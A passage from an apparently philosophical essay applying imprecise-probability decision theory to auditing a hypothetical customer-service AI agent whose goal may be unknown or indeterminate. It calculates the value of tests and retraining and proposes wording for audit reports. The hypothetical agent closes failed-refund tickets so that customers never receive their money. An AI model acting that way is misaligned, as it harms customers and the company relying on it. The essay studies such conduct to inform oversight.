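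*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), which Rinard was answering, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) explains the dispute with two bets on a claim that someone knows nothing about. One bet loses 10 if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false. The other wins 15 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5, but someone who is offered them one at a time and looks only at the worst case each time will refuse both. On Rinard's theory, it is indeterminate whether refusing either bet alone is permissible, but refusing both is determinately impermissible, because it doesn't maximize expected value on any credence function in the set.

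Bradley objects that the theory also forbids a kind of caution that many people find reasonable. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know the chances of red and not red. But no single credence function supports both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Rinard's theory therefore rules out the combination. The objection is weaker when a goal is unfixed, because people who avoid betting on blue are being cautious about their ignorance of a definite fact, the number of blue marbles in the urn.

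Both theories have more trouble with compromises. Suppose the company can also deploy the agent with human checks, which is worth 4 if the agent is aligned and −1 if it isn't. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in alignment should choose the checks, which are worth 1.5 on average, compared with −15 for deploying freely. But if the set contains only the credences 1 (on A1) and 0 (on A2), the checks are never the best option, so Williams's rule forbids them and Rinard's makes them determinately impermissible. Williams regards this "anti-compromise stance" as the most characteristic feature of his account. The stance may suit Alpha, but a company would be wrong to reject human checks because they were only second best on each attribution.

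Field's paper offers no rule for decisions. If we put his two credences of 0 into the usual formula, deploying gets a value of 0, the same as withholding, which can't be right when the only candidate outcomes are 10 and −40. Caie suggests, more usefully, that the usual calculation still works if we assign probabilities and values to whole possible situations, including those in which it is indeterminate whether some claim is true. The company would then assign a value to deploying an agent whose goal is unfixed, instead of trying to combine the values for A1 and A2.

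### What is a test worth?

Suppose first that the goal is merely unknown, and the company's credence that the agent is aligned is 0.7. Deploying the agent has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5, and withholding it is worth 0, so the company should withhold it unless its credence rises above 0.8. With a perfect test, there is a 70% chance that the agent would pass and the company would gain 10 by deploying it, and a 30% chance that it would fail and the company would get 0 by withholding it. The test would raise the company's expected value from 0 to 7, so the company should be willing to pay up to 7 for it.

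The test doesn't have to be perfect. If it passed every aligned agent but also 10% of misaligned ones, it would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.03 × 40 = 5.8.

If the goal is unfixed, no test can show whether it is A1 or A2, so the company should pay nothing for a test that is supposed to. Field describes a similar difference among mathematicians who study the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are. The usual axioms don't settle it. Mathematicians who think it has a definite answer look for evidence, while those who think our concept of a set leaves it open regard talk of evidence as misguided and are happy to develop the mathematics both with the hypothesis and with its negation.

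Unlike mathematicians, the company can change the agent so that the question has an answer. Retraining it on more ordinary tickets wouldn't help, because A1 and A2 recommend the same actions there. The retraining would have to include failed refunds and reward the agent only if the money arrived. Suppose this costs 2 and has a 60% chance of producing an agent that definitely has A1, and otherwise produces one that has A2. If the company can then test the new agent perfectly for free, retraining is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. Without the test, deploying the agent would be worth −10, so the company would still have to withhold it and would have wasted the 2.

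The right order therefore depends on whether the goal is unknown or unfixed. If it is unknown, retraining straight away is worth 4 and testing alone is worth 7. Testing first and retraining only if the agent fails is better, at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If the goal is unfixed, the company can retrain without testing the old agent first.

### Does the company's payoff depend on the goal?

These calculations treat 10 and −40 as the values of deploying agents with particular goals. But these payoffs, like the monthly losses from the ticket agent, depend on what the agent does. If two agents would handle every ticket the same way, they are worth the same to the company, whatever we say about their goals.

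Suppose an agent that kept working on all 100 failed-refund tickets would be worth 10, one that closed them all would be worth −40, and each closure reduces the value by the same amount, 0.5. Deploying version two, which would close 48 tickets, is then worth 10 − 48 × 0.5 = −14, so the company should withhold it. The company can decide this without a credence in "version two is aligned" and without choosing at random. An agent that closed only ten tickets would be worth 5, and the company should deploy it even if philosophers couldn't agree on whether it had A1.

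The company differs from Alpha here because it cares about refunds, which it can count. Williams chose personal identity as an example because people care about their own survival for its own sake. Even if Alpha knew everything about how Omega will live, he still might not know what the investment is worth to him.

Tests can be valuable for the same reason even if the goal is unfixed. They can't show whether version two has A1 or A2, but they can show that it closes about half of these tickets. Likewise, when the goal is unknown, finding out that version one has A2 is useful because the company doesn't yet know how version one would treat failed refunds. If the company already knew what version one would do on every possible ticket, learning its goal would add nothing useful.

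### When an unfixed goal still matters

No company knows all of that, and a fixed goal makes the gaps much easier to fill. Once engineers know that version one has A2, they can predict what it will do on the 101st failed refund and make a reasonable guess about a new job, such as answering complaints on social media. They know nothing comparable about version two. If the 100 split tickets were a random sample from a much larger set, the company could estimate that version two closes between 38% and 58% of such tickets. But that estimate applies only to tickets of the same kind, so it would be little help in predicting how version two would handle complaints on social media.

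The company can therefore trust an agent with a known, acceptable goal beyond the kinds of work it has been tested on, although the agent can still make mistakes. The company should use an agent with an unfixed goal only for the kinds of work on which it has measured the results, and it should measure them again after each update. Version two's choices depend on things like stray line breaks, so even a small change to the weights might alter which tickets it closes.

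An unfixed goal also matters to people who care about the goal itself. Imagine someone who pays for a companion chatbot and wants it to care about their welfare, not about whether they renew their subscription. Suppose attributing either goal to the chatbot explains everything it would ever say equally well. This person couldn't learn what they want to know even from a complete record of its behaviour, so they are in much the same position as Alpha. The rules Williams and Rinard propose are much more relevant here than to the ticket company. The user could reasonably decide that a tie between the two attributions isn't good enough.

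The distinction matters for some questions of blame. If version one closes a ticket and the customer never gets the refund, we can say that it gave up on the refund because the customer already seemed satisfied. If version two does the same, there may be no fact about whether it was pursuing the wrong goal or failing to pursue the right one. A court might still have to rule on what the agent was trying to do. Williams thinks that one version of his account, in which people forced to act make up their minds arbitrarily, handles indeterminacy in the law very well. But if the company knew that the agent would abandon about half of these customers and deployed it anyway, the company is to blame whether or not the agent had a definite goal.

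### When nobody knows which diagnosis is right

Suppose the company can't tell whether the agent's goal is unknown or unfixed. As before, it thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent definitely has A1, a 20% chance that it definitely has A2, and a 50% chance that it is like version two. Deploying the agent is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) + 0.5 × (−14) = −12. If a test revealed how the agent would treat failed refunds, the company would deploy it only in the first case, so the test is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.

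Engineers who assumed that every agent has a definite goal would leave out the third possibility and rescale the other two to 60% and 40%. They would then overestimate the agent's chance of passing and value the test at 6, twice what it is worth.

A small test can give strong evidence about which diagnosis is right. If the company picked ten of the 100 split tickets at random, version one would close all ten, while version two would have only about a 1 in 2,600 chance of doing so. A mixed result is harder to interpret, because the engineers may have missed a pattern, such as a difference in the agent's instructions.

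Looking for such a pattern can be worthwhile. If the engineers could tell in advance which tickets the agent would close, they could send those to human staff and deploy the agent for the rest. That would be worth up to 10, less the cost of the staff. If they think there is a 20% chance of finding a pattern, they should spend no more than 2 on the search. As the search goes on without success, that chance falls, and at some point retraining becomes the better use of their money. Field's advice not to speculate applies only to the extent that they are confident there is nothing to find.

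### What should an audit report say?

An auditor who writes "we could not determine whether the agent is aligned" may be telling the truth under any of these diagnoses. But readers will probably assume that the agent has a definite goal and that more testing would reveal it. An accurate report would be more specific:

| | Goal unknown | Goal unfixed | Diagnosis unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | It has A1 or A2, and we don't know which. | A1 and A2 explain its behaviour about equally well, and further facts would not favour either. | It may have A1, it may have A2, or nothing may settle which. |
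| Failed refunds | We have not staged any. | It closes 48 of 100, in no pattern that we could find. | We have not staged any. |
| Chance that it is aligned | 70% | We give no figure, because there is no hidden answer to estimate. | 30% that it is, 20% that it isn't, 50% that the question has no settled answer. |
| Next step | Stage some failed refunds. | Retrain it on failed refunds, or send them to staff. | Stage ten failed refunds. If the results are mixed, look for a pattern. |

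An auditor who declines to answer "yes" or "no" in a report on an unfixed goal isn't admitting ignorance. Dorr makes the same point about borderline cases in general. The auditor should say so explicitly, because the client may otherwise think the work is unfinished.

The auditor should also not summarise the tie as "50% aligned", because a client could mistake that for a probability. Based on the 48 closures, the client can expect that about half of these customers won't get their money.
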